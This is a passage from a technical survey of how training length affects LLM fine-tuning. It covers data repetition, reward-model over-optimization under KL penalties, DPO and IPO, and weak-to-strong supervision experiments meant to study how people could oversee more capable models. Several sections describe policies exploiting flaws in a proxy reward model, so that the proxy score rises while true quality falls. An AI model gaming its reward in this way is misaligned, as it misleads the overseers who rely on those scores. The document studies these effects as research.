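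Parameter distance separated the fragile models from the robust ones. Models that had seen each solution about eight times had moved their weights by 2.0% to 2.8% of their length, and the others by at most 1.2%, despite equal stopping times. Sheikh guesses that repeated texts produce similar gradients, which add up, while the gradients of varied texts partly cancel. Behavioral distance was a less reliable sign of fragility. A model trained once on unusually predictable solutions changed its output distribution about three-quarters as much as the fragile model did, but was almost as robust as the robust models.

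Five steps of reasoning training restored nearly all the lost accuracy, so the later training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Merging the LoRA weights into the model and starting a new set also prevented the loss in the 267-step stage, but only partly at the higher rate. The direction of the effect was consistent across repeated experiments, but its size ranged from 13 to 61 points in the 20-step test.

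These results concern an ability the model already had, since it solved 94.7% of the problems before fine-tuning. To test a new ability, Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7. After the same number of steps, the model solved 66.3% of new problems if it had seen each example once, but 37.9% if it had seen fewer examples about eight times each. Repetition may therefore work better for drawing out existing abilities than for teaching new ones.

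### Epoch counts in published recipes

Published recipes mostly use more epochs for smaller datasets. Several of the figures below come from Kopiczko and colleagues' survey of earlier work.

| Model | Supervised training data | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 examples | 15, with a checkpoint from epochs 5 to 10 |
| LIMO | At most about 1,000 reasoning examples | 15 |
| s1 | About 1,000 reasoning examples | 5 |
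| InstructGPT | About 13,000 prompts | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A large curated set | 2 to 3 |
| Olmo 3 | More than 2 million examples | 2 |

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training for three epochs on much larger datasets, with 47 billion training tokens for one version of the model and 167 billion for another. The learning rate peaked at 0.00003, a tenth of the pretraining peak, and fell to 0.000003. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the length of supervised training in tokens instead of epochs. Its largest model, with 375 billion weights, trained on 280 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 50 billion more while the rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights trained on 250 billion tokens in only 2,500 steps, about a twentieth as many as in the data repetition experiments.

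These are fixed budgets, and Kopiczko and colleagues point out that such reports usually list the number of epochs as a recipe detail without testing alternatives. The reports therefore show what developers did but are only weak evidence of the best training length.

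## Training length in preference optimization

Preference optimization usually includes an explicit penalty on behavioral distance, measured as KL divergence from the model that training starts with. That model has normally been through supervised fine-tuning already, so w0 now stands for its weights. The stopping point can still matter, even though the penalty might be expected to make the model settle at some distance from its start. In many experiments, the answers improve for a while and then get worse, and in one popular method the penalty may not limit the distance at all.

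### Reward models and the KL penalty

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the answer that a person or another model preferred, y_w (the winner), and the answer it beat, y_l (the loser). A reward model learns to give each answer a score r(x, y) so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

probability that y_w wins = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

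Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The reward model's loss is the average of −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, and π0 the starting model. The usual objective is to maximize

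average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π0)

where the average is over the model's own answers and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5, if one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4.

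The penalty also keeps the probability of bad answers above zero. If an answer scores two points below another, the ratio of its probability to the other's falls to e^(−4), or about 2%, of its former value. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once penalized training is near its optimum, making bad answers any rarer must lower the objective.

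### Over-optimization

A reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, so an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model scores it incorrectly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this affects training. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion weights in place of people. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

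The gold score rose at first and later fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed these formulas, where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods:

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

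The formula for reinforcement learning also shows how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong time. At k times the best distance d, the gain is k · (1 − ln k) times the best gain, whatever the values of a and b. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping halfway to the best step keeps about 85% of the gain, while training twice as long keeps only 61% and training 2.7 times as long leaves none. When the best stopping point is uncertain, it is therefore safer to err on the early side.

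Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores. The best KL was almost the same for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. Training the reward model for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons led to the same gold score as training it for one epoch, while one epoch on 8,000 comparisons led to a substantially higher one.

### The penalty compared with stopping

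Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. In a separate set, they varied the penalty's strength, using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion weights each. With a strong enough penalty, KL leveled off, but the gold score at any given KL was about the same with or without a penalty. They describe the penalty's effect as "akin to early stopping".

An idealized form of reinforcement learning explains why. Suppose that each step finds the model that maximizes the average reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous step's model, where η is the step size. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes these updates, a form of mirror descent. Each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(η · r) and rescales the results to sum to 1. By the stopping time t, the step size times the number of steps, the model is

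π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp( t · r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

This is exactly the best model under a KL penalty with β = 1/t. In the quadratic model, the same relation between stopping time and penalty strength was only approximate. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar result in continuous time, where training time and penalty strength appear only as a ratio.

Adding the penalty to these updates does not change the path either. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) gives the update for a run with a KL penalty. If we treat a whole answer as a single action, applying that update T times replaces t in the formula above with

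(1/β) · (1 − (1 + ηβ)^(−T))

This number rises toward 1/β and stays there. A penalized run therefore passes through the same models as an unpenalized one, then stops changing.

Suppose a model can give three answers, with starting probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1.5, but their true values are 0, 1 and 0, so the reward model mistakenly scores the rare third answer highest.

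| Stopping time t | Matching β | KL from start | Reward-model score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no training | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.08 | 1.38 | 0.25 |

Training first makes the good answer more common and the worthless one less common. Later the third answer becomes the most common, and the true value falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Stopping at t = 2 gives the same model as training to convergence with β = 0.5. A developer who sees only the reward model's score can't tell that either is a good choice.

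The experiments by Gao and colleagues only partly match the idealized theory, in which two models at the same KL on this path have the same proxy score. In the experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the best model under a KL penalty is also the best under a hard limit on KL, so no other model at that distance has a higher proxy score. The unpenalized runs must therefore have fallen short of the best proxy score possible at their KL, and the penalty brought the model closer to it. The gold score did not rise with the proxy score.

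The result from Gao and colleagues may not hold in general. They warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The algorithm they used, PPO, also discourages large changes from one update to the next, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained. The gold model was itself a neural network and may have made some of the same mistakes as the proxies.

### Direct preference optimization

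Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues solved the formula for the best penalized model for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

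−ln σ(β · h), with h = ln( π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x) ) − ln( π(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x) )

The number h measures how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.693. The gradient is proportional to σ(−β · h), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when β · h is 1, and 0.007 when it is 5. Pairs the model already ranks confidently therefore have a small but nonzero influence.

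The penalty works as intended if people disagree about a pair. When 80% of them prefer y_w, the average loss is lowest at h = ln(4)/β, which is 13.9 for β = 0.1 and 1.39 for β = 1, so a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### When every pair has a clear winner

A preference dataset usually has only one label per pair, so the winner appears to win 100% of the time. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model that minimizes the DPO loss then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. More labels do not always solve this, because if 80% of people prefer one answer, five independent labelers will still all choose it about a third of the time.

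The table shows the loss for one such pair. The last column is for IPO, an alternative from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that uses the loss (h − 1/(2β))².

| Widening of the gap, h | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | DPO loss, β = 0.5 | IPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.079 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.007 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.00000000001 | 2,025 |

Both DPO columns keep falling toward zero, so no finite gap is best. IPO has a target gap of 5 and penalizes going past it. If the two answers were the only ones possible and started out equally likely, the losing answer would have a probability of 0.7% at a gap of 5 and 0.005% at a gap of 10.

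In DPO, β therefore affects how fast the gap h widens, but only stopping training sets its final value. Suppose h is the model's only weight and follows gradient flow. At t = 100, the gap is about 4.5 for both β = 0.1 and β = 1. By t = 10,000, the higher β has limited the gap to 9.2, compared with 46 for β = 0.1, but the gap is still growing in both cases.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same weakness in principle, because a response that always wins would need an infinitely higher reward than its rival. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit these preferences and give finite scores, so the KL penalty still limits how far the final model moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one remedy, but they prefer to change the loss.

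"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO and IPO on problems with three possible answers, training for 18,000 steps. When one answer beat both others, DPO moved nearly all the probability to it, however strong the tested penalty for moving away from the starting model. IPO stayed near the starting model when the penalty was strong. The experiments did not include language models, where many preference pairs share the same weights and fitting one pair can interfere with fitting another.

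### When quality peaks

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimization in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

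For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. With weak penalties, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model peaked within the first quarter of a single epoch and got worse as KL continued to rise. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fit these results well. IPO was less prone to over-optimization, especially in the largest model. The smallest model reached high KL values while performing poorly.

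In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) gave Mistral 7B one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers to about 64,000 prompts. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. Yet its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 7.00 out of 10 after one epoch and 7.34 after three. Longer DPO training did hurt performance when the model had first done more than one epoch of supervised fine-tuning.

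A low learning rate may explain part of the difference. Tunstall and colleagues used batches of 32 and a peak rate of 0.0000005, so three epochs gave a stopping time of only about 0.0015. MT-Bench scores may also have hidden a decline, because the judge, GPT-4, tends to favor long answers. Rafailov and colleagues cite a finding that DPO models' answers keep getting longer during training, even after their true quality stops improving. In their own experiments, penalizing length did not remove over-optimization.

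More recent results suggest that three epochs may have been close to the peak. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also trained on UltraFeedback, and one of their starting models was a supervised version of Zephyr. For every starting model they tried, the DPO model's win rate against that starting model rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

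### Falling probabilities of preferred answers

During DPO training, the preferred answers often become less likely. This can happen because the loss for each pair depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.001%. The gap has widened by ln(100) ≈ 4.6, so the loss has fallen, but almost two percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair.

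Some decline in the log-probability of the preferred answers is expected during training. The starting model has often trained on these answers, so its own distribution resembles theirs. The average change in their log-probability is then roughly −KL(π0‖π), where π0 is the starting model and π is the current one, and this becomes more negative as the model moves away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found that as these probabilities fell, quality improved at first and then got worse, so a falling probability alone is not a reason to stop.

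Preference optimization can move probability to answers outside the training data. Suppose two labelers disagree about a pair of answers, and the model could also give a third answer that nobody has compared. The DPO loss is equally low whether the model gives each answer in the pair a probability of 50% or moves all its probability to the third. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO, IPO and SLiC all shift substantial probability to answers outside the data.

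A separate KL term can restrain such shifts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that DPO and IPO made a model significantly worse at common-sense reasoning and mathematics, which the preference data did not cover, while a method with its own KL term preserved these abilities. IPO's target gap therefore does not protect a model on prompts or answers that the comparisons leave out.

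### Stronger penalties and stopping rules

The usual rule of stopping at the lowest held-out loss works poorly for DPO. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint it selected did not give the best answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the quality of summaries. A developer therefore has to generate answers during training and judge them directly.

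Raising β, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is an alternative to stopping early, but it can also prevent useful changes. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening the penalty generally improved two seven-billion-parameter models, until the penalty became too weak.

Another option is to change the form of the penalty. χ²PO uses a divergence that grows with the ratio π/π0 itself instead of its logarithm. An answer that has become 100 times as likely counts as 4.6 in the KL average but as 100 in χ²PO's. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this divergence makes χ²PO provably robust to over-optimization, unlike standard DPO. Barla and colleagues point out that the proof requires the starting model to have written the answers in the dataset. UltraFeedback doesn't meet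 this condition, because its answers come from other models, including GPT-4.

Their own method, PEPO, trains several copies of the model on separate parts of the data. It bases each answer's probability on the copy that assigns it the lowest probability, so an answer becomes common only if every copy assigns it a high one. With two or three copies, depending on the model, performance rose and then leveled off instead of falling. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method, at its best epoch, won against the starting model.

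| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| χ²PO | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO with an added supervised loss | 69.7 | 72.4 |

The comparison uses each method's best epoch, so better stopping does not explain PEPO's advantage here. PEPO's stable performance is a separate advantage, because a developer who stops training late loses little.

A stopping rule can also be based on KL divergence. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested one in distillation, where a model writes answers and learns from a teacher's predictions on them. The rule ends training once the divergence from the teacher has fallen far enough. In nine runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, one threshold stopped training after about 49 steps instead of 260, and accuracy was 1.09 percentage points lower on average. But the researchers compared thresholds only after the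 runs had finished, and they caution that the results do not validate a threshold for other pairs of models. The rule also measures distance from the teacher rather than the starting model, so it would need changes for preference training.

### Reinforcement learning without a KL term

When a program can check whether an answer is correct, researchers often drop the KL penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with and without the penalty. Average accuracy rose from 41.5% before training to 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. The comparison covers only one small model, and it measures how well the model learned the kind of task it was trained on, not how much it forgot.

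The idealized updates suggest why leaving out the penalty can be safe. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others 0, each step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. With unlimited training, the model therefore converges to the starting model's distribution over correct answers. For a prompt that the starting model answers correctly 10% of the time, the KL divergence from the starting model never exceeds ln(10) ≈ 2.3 nats. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* also proves that the remaining shortfall in accuracy on this prompt is at most ln(10) divided by the stopping time. If the checker makes no mistakes, further training does not lower the true reward.

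A learned reward model gives different scores to different good answers, so with unlimited training the fine-tuned model would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if that score is a mistake. Early stopping or a penalty therefore matters much more than it would if all good answers had the same score.

Real training also departs from the idealized path because GRPO rescales its rewards as the success rate changes and prompts share the network's weights. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a KL term, the objective does not depend on the starting model, which allows severe forgetting. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well under that objective as one that keeps its original variety. Whether the model stays close to its starting point then depends on the algorithm and the length of training. This may be why *Retaining by Doing*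 found little harm from removing the KL penalty in most cases, while *CFA* found severe forgetting without one.

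## Weak-to-strong experiments

In the proofs about wrong labels, a student model can become more accurate than its weak supervisor if training stops before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced training on a weak supervisor's labels for language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They found that a better stopping point often existed, but they used true labels to find it, and their setup assumes that true labels are unavailable.

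### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. If such a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, for example, nobody might be able to check it reliably. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples.
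2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is called the ceiling.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A high PGR doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy, as a side experiment with images shows. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%, labeled photographs for training two stronger pretrained networks. The larger network reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true ones, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling, a PGR of 42%. The smaller one reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

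The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | A yes/no label, in 22 datasets | The best move | Which of two chatbot answers people prefer |
| Length of training | Up to 2 epochs | 5 epochs | 1 epoch |
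| Stopping rule | Agreement with weak labels | None | None |
| PGR | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | From near zero to above 40% | Usually about 10% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. Larger students had a higher PGR on language tasks but a lower one in chess. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, so the best stopping point for them may have been before any training.

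### Overfitting within one epoch

A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this imitation can develop without the student seeing any example twice, because if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, the student can learn that pattern from new examples just as it learns the task.

Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modeling. When the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout the single epoch of training, but when it was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the epoch ended. They saw the same pattern on language tasks.

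They then measured how much a better choice of checkpoint would have helped. Ground-truth stopping picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on true labels, while weak-label stopping picks the one that agrees best with the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. The table gives the gain in PGR from ground-truth stopping, in percentage points.

| | Compared with the end of training | Compared with weak-label stopping |
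|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | About 5 | Not reported |
| Language tasks | 15 | 10 |

The difference between the two figures for language tasks suggests that early stopping on weak labels gained about 5 points of PGR over training to the end. A supervisor without true labels could have obtained only those 5 points. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy, and 5 points of PGR equal 1.

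Burns and colleagues say ground-truth stopping is "cheating" and not a valid method. They also note it may slightly overstate the best accuracy, because test scores are noisy and the highest is partly luck. The experiment shows that better checkpoints existed, but not that a supervisor could have found them.

Weak-label stopping can miss the best checkpoint because its held-out labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and the ceiling is 90%. Two checkpoints of the student might compare as follows:

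| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the supervisor's 70 correct answers | 65 | 68 |
| Agrees with the supervisor's 30 wrong answers | 15 | 22 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| PGR | 50% | 30% |

When the supervisor is wrong on a yes/no question, a student that disagrees with it is right. The earlier checkpoint is therefore right on 65 + 15 = 80 questions and the later one on 68 + 8 = 76. Weak-label stopping would choose the later checkpoint, which is less accurate.

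Better stopping could also add to the gains from other methods. In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without using preference labels. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, and adding ground-truth stopping brought it to about 30% to 40%.

A student model could learn its supervisor's mistakes and still retain information about the correct answers. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen models' activations, using true labels. The classifier was 72% accurate with the original pretrained models and 78% accurate with models fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the students' own answers were less accurate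 than the classifier's.

### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' wrong answers, even without early stopping. If students simply learned as much of the supervisor's behavior as they could, the largest ones should copy the most mistakes. Early stopping is therefore not the only reason a student can beat its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi list early stopping as one of several explanations in the theoretical literature, along with greater capacity and different regularization.

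This finding is compatible with the decline in accuracy when the gap between the models was large. For example, a large student could copy 20% of the mistakes at its best checkpoint and 40% at the end of training, while a small one copied 60% throughout. The large student would have overfitted more during training but still copied fewer mistakes.

Several common restraints on training did not clearly improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout, a moving average of the weights, and LoRA with various numbers of trainable weights. They also tried training a new output layer before the rest of the network, to avoid damaging pretrained features. The experiments were preliminary and not thoroughly tuned, and they suggest that such restraints could matter more when students are better at fitting weak labels.

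Burns and colleagues' list does not include a penalty toward the pretrained weights w0. Neither weight decay nor LoRA is a substitute for one, so these experiments don't show whether such a penalty could have replaced ground-truth early stopping. They do suggest that the desired behavior should be natural to the student, so bringing it out would not require changing the model much.

### The confidence loss

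The most successful method on language tasks lets the student disagree with its supervisor. The confidence loss trains the student toward a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes":

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · rounded answer

The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cutoff for rounding is set so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which suits datasets with equal numbers of both labels.

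Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the student gives it 0.3, which rounds to 0. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which moves the student further toward "no". Without the confidence loss, the target would be 0.8. Even if the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 1, the target would be only 0.25. Once α reaches 0.75, the weak label alone can't push the student from a "no" to a "yes" on that example, though training on other examples still can.

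The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. It also made the choice of checkpoint less important. When the gap between the models was large, early stopping on ground-truth labels beat early stopping on weak labels by 15 points of PGR with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

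Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as regularization toward knowledge already in the pretrained model. Unlike a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, it uses the student's current answers as the reference, and these can change during training. The loss therefore does not limit how far the student's behavior moves from its starting point. It protects the student's correct answers only if the student keeps them while α is still small.

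### Mistakes that are easy to imitate

A future model might imitate people much better than these students imitated their supervisors. Burns and colleagues studied this case with experiments in which the supervisors' mistakes were easier to learn.

One experiment used a language model's activations on science questions as input features for simple linear classifiers. The supervisors saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. Trained on the supervisors' labels, the student was hardly more accurate than they were. Trained instead on true labels with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels. When random errors were added to one supervisor's labels, the student reached about that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors but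 kept the supervisor's own.

Burns and colleagues also compared kinds of mistakes in fine-tuned language models, with the same share of wrong labels each time. The kind of mistake affected how the student changed during training:

- With a weak model's mistakes, the student often improved at first and then began to copy them.
- With wrong labels on the longest prompts, the student learned the mistakes much faster.
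- With random mistakes, the student often kept improving throughout training.

A stopping time that works for one kind of mistake could therefore be too late for another and earlier than necessary for a third, as the proofs about wrong labels would predict.

In the most extreme experiment, every prompt included an extra sentence that stated the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's own, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying a word. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. If copying is this easy to learn, there may be no useful period of training before the student learns it.

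### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Each student trained with LoRA for up to three epochs, with early stopping based on a validation set labeled only by the supervisor. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for improvement.

EleutherAI's replication used weak labels instead of true labels to decide when to stop training, and it confirmed that students can outperform their supervisors under this method. It doesn't show how much the stopping contributed, because EleutherAI did not compare the stopped students with students trained to the end.

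The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence for an average improvement was weak, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 in two tests. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who had found little benefit for models of about these sizes.

EleutherAI also tried to limit overfitting by training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's labels. Even if the second copy imitated those labels perfectly, it would still be as good as the first. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve the results. Neither did other changes to the loss, or dropping or replacing labels that disagreed with simple classifiers trained on the student's activations.

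EleutherAI explains weak-to-strong training in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, but the pretrained student's prior favors the truth. Further training gives the labels more weight relative to that prior, much as in the Bayesian account of early stopping in linear regression.

### Filtering the labels

Another way to keep a model from learning its supervisor's mistakes is to remove them from the data. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were about 70% to 80% accurate. Later studies had more success with other filters.

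Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, worked on mathematics problems that require written solutions. In the first stage, they had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept only questions on which enough answers agreed. This raised the share of correct labels but removed many hard questions. In the second stage, they had the fine-tuned student answer the discarded questions and kept its consistent answers. They then trained the original student again on both sets.

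The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGR in parentheses. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| | Supervisor | All weak labels | After first stage | After second stage | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 (7%) | 80.3 (99%) | 81.5 (121%) | 80.4 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 (36%) | 34.4 (113%) | 35.2 (121%) | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 (51%) | 71.1 (83%) | 72.9 (90%) | 75.7 |
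| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 (66%) | 21.2 (120%) | 21.8 (127%) | 19.6 |

A PGR above 100% means that the student did better than the same model trained on true labels, so the ceiling is not a strict limit. Perhaps the supervisors' detailed solutions were easier to learn from than the solutions in the datasets.

Shi and colleagues trained for a fixed two epochs, so removing examples also shortened training. Some of the first stage's benefit could have come from taking fewer steps. Taking fewer steps is probably not the main explanation, because the second stage lengthened training by adding examples back and still improved the results.

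The choice of filter raises the same problem as ground-truth stopping. The table shows the best result at each stage, as measured on the test questions. For Llama 3 on MATH, the first stage reached 34.4% accuracy when it required 70% of the supervisor's answers to agree, but only 22.6%, below the supervisor's accuracy, when it required all ten to agree. For DeepSeek on MATH, the best threshold was 30%. Shi and colleagues say that choosing thresholds automatically remains an open problem.

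The gains were smaller on classification tasks. With Qwen-14B as the student, the method raised PGR from 49.5% to 60.8% on a set of science questions.

### Learning which labels to trust

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a supervisor's activations at the end of each answer, whether the answer was correct. They trained the network on a dataset with true labels, then used it to filter the supervisor's answers on other datasets. They trained the student on the highest-scoring answers.

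They report "recovery", which measures improvement from the untrained student instead of from the supervisor. The two measures can differ greatly. In the table, OLMo2-1B supervises OLMo2-13B. The accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice tests, and PGR is calculated from them.

| | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | | 0% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
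| Student trained on random weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Student trained on trusted labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Student trained on true labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Here the student would have a PGR of 81% if training stopped before the first step. A high PGR can therefore reflect ability the student had before training rather than ability it gained from the weak labels. In a related result, Burns and colleagues found that their largest models did about as well on several language tasks with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning.

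Training on unfiltered weak labels can also be worse than no training. When Gemma 3-1B supervised Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics, reinforcement learning with random weak labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%. With trusted labels, accuracy rose to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% achieved with true labels.

In chess, the trust network helped mainly by choosing good puzzles to train on, and removing wrong labels explains only part of the gain from filtering. Qwen3-14B solved 38.1% of test puzzles after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 44.1% after training on trusted ones. When correct moves replaced the weak labels, it solved 39.9% after training on randomly chosen puzzles and 43.6% after training on the trusted puzzles.

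Passing labels through a chain of increasingly large models raised the score further, to 48.2%. Burns and colleagues had also improved PGR in chess by placing two intermediate models between the supervisor and the student, though this helped little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared these filters under a fixed training recipe, so they did not test early stopping. The method also needs true labels from a similar task. When they trained the network on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, it distinguished correct answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

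### An automated search for better methods

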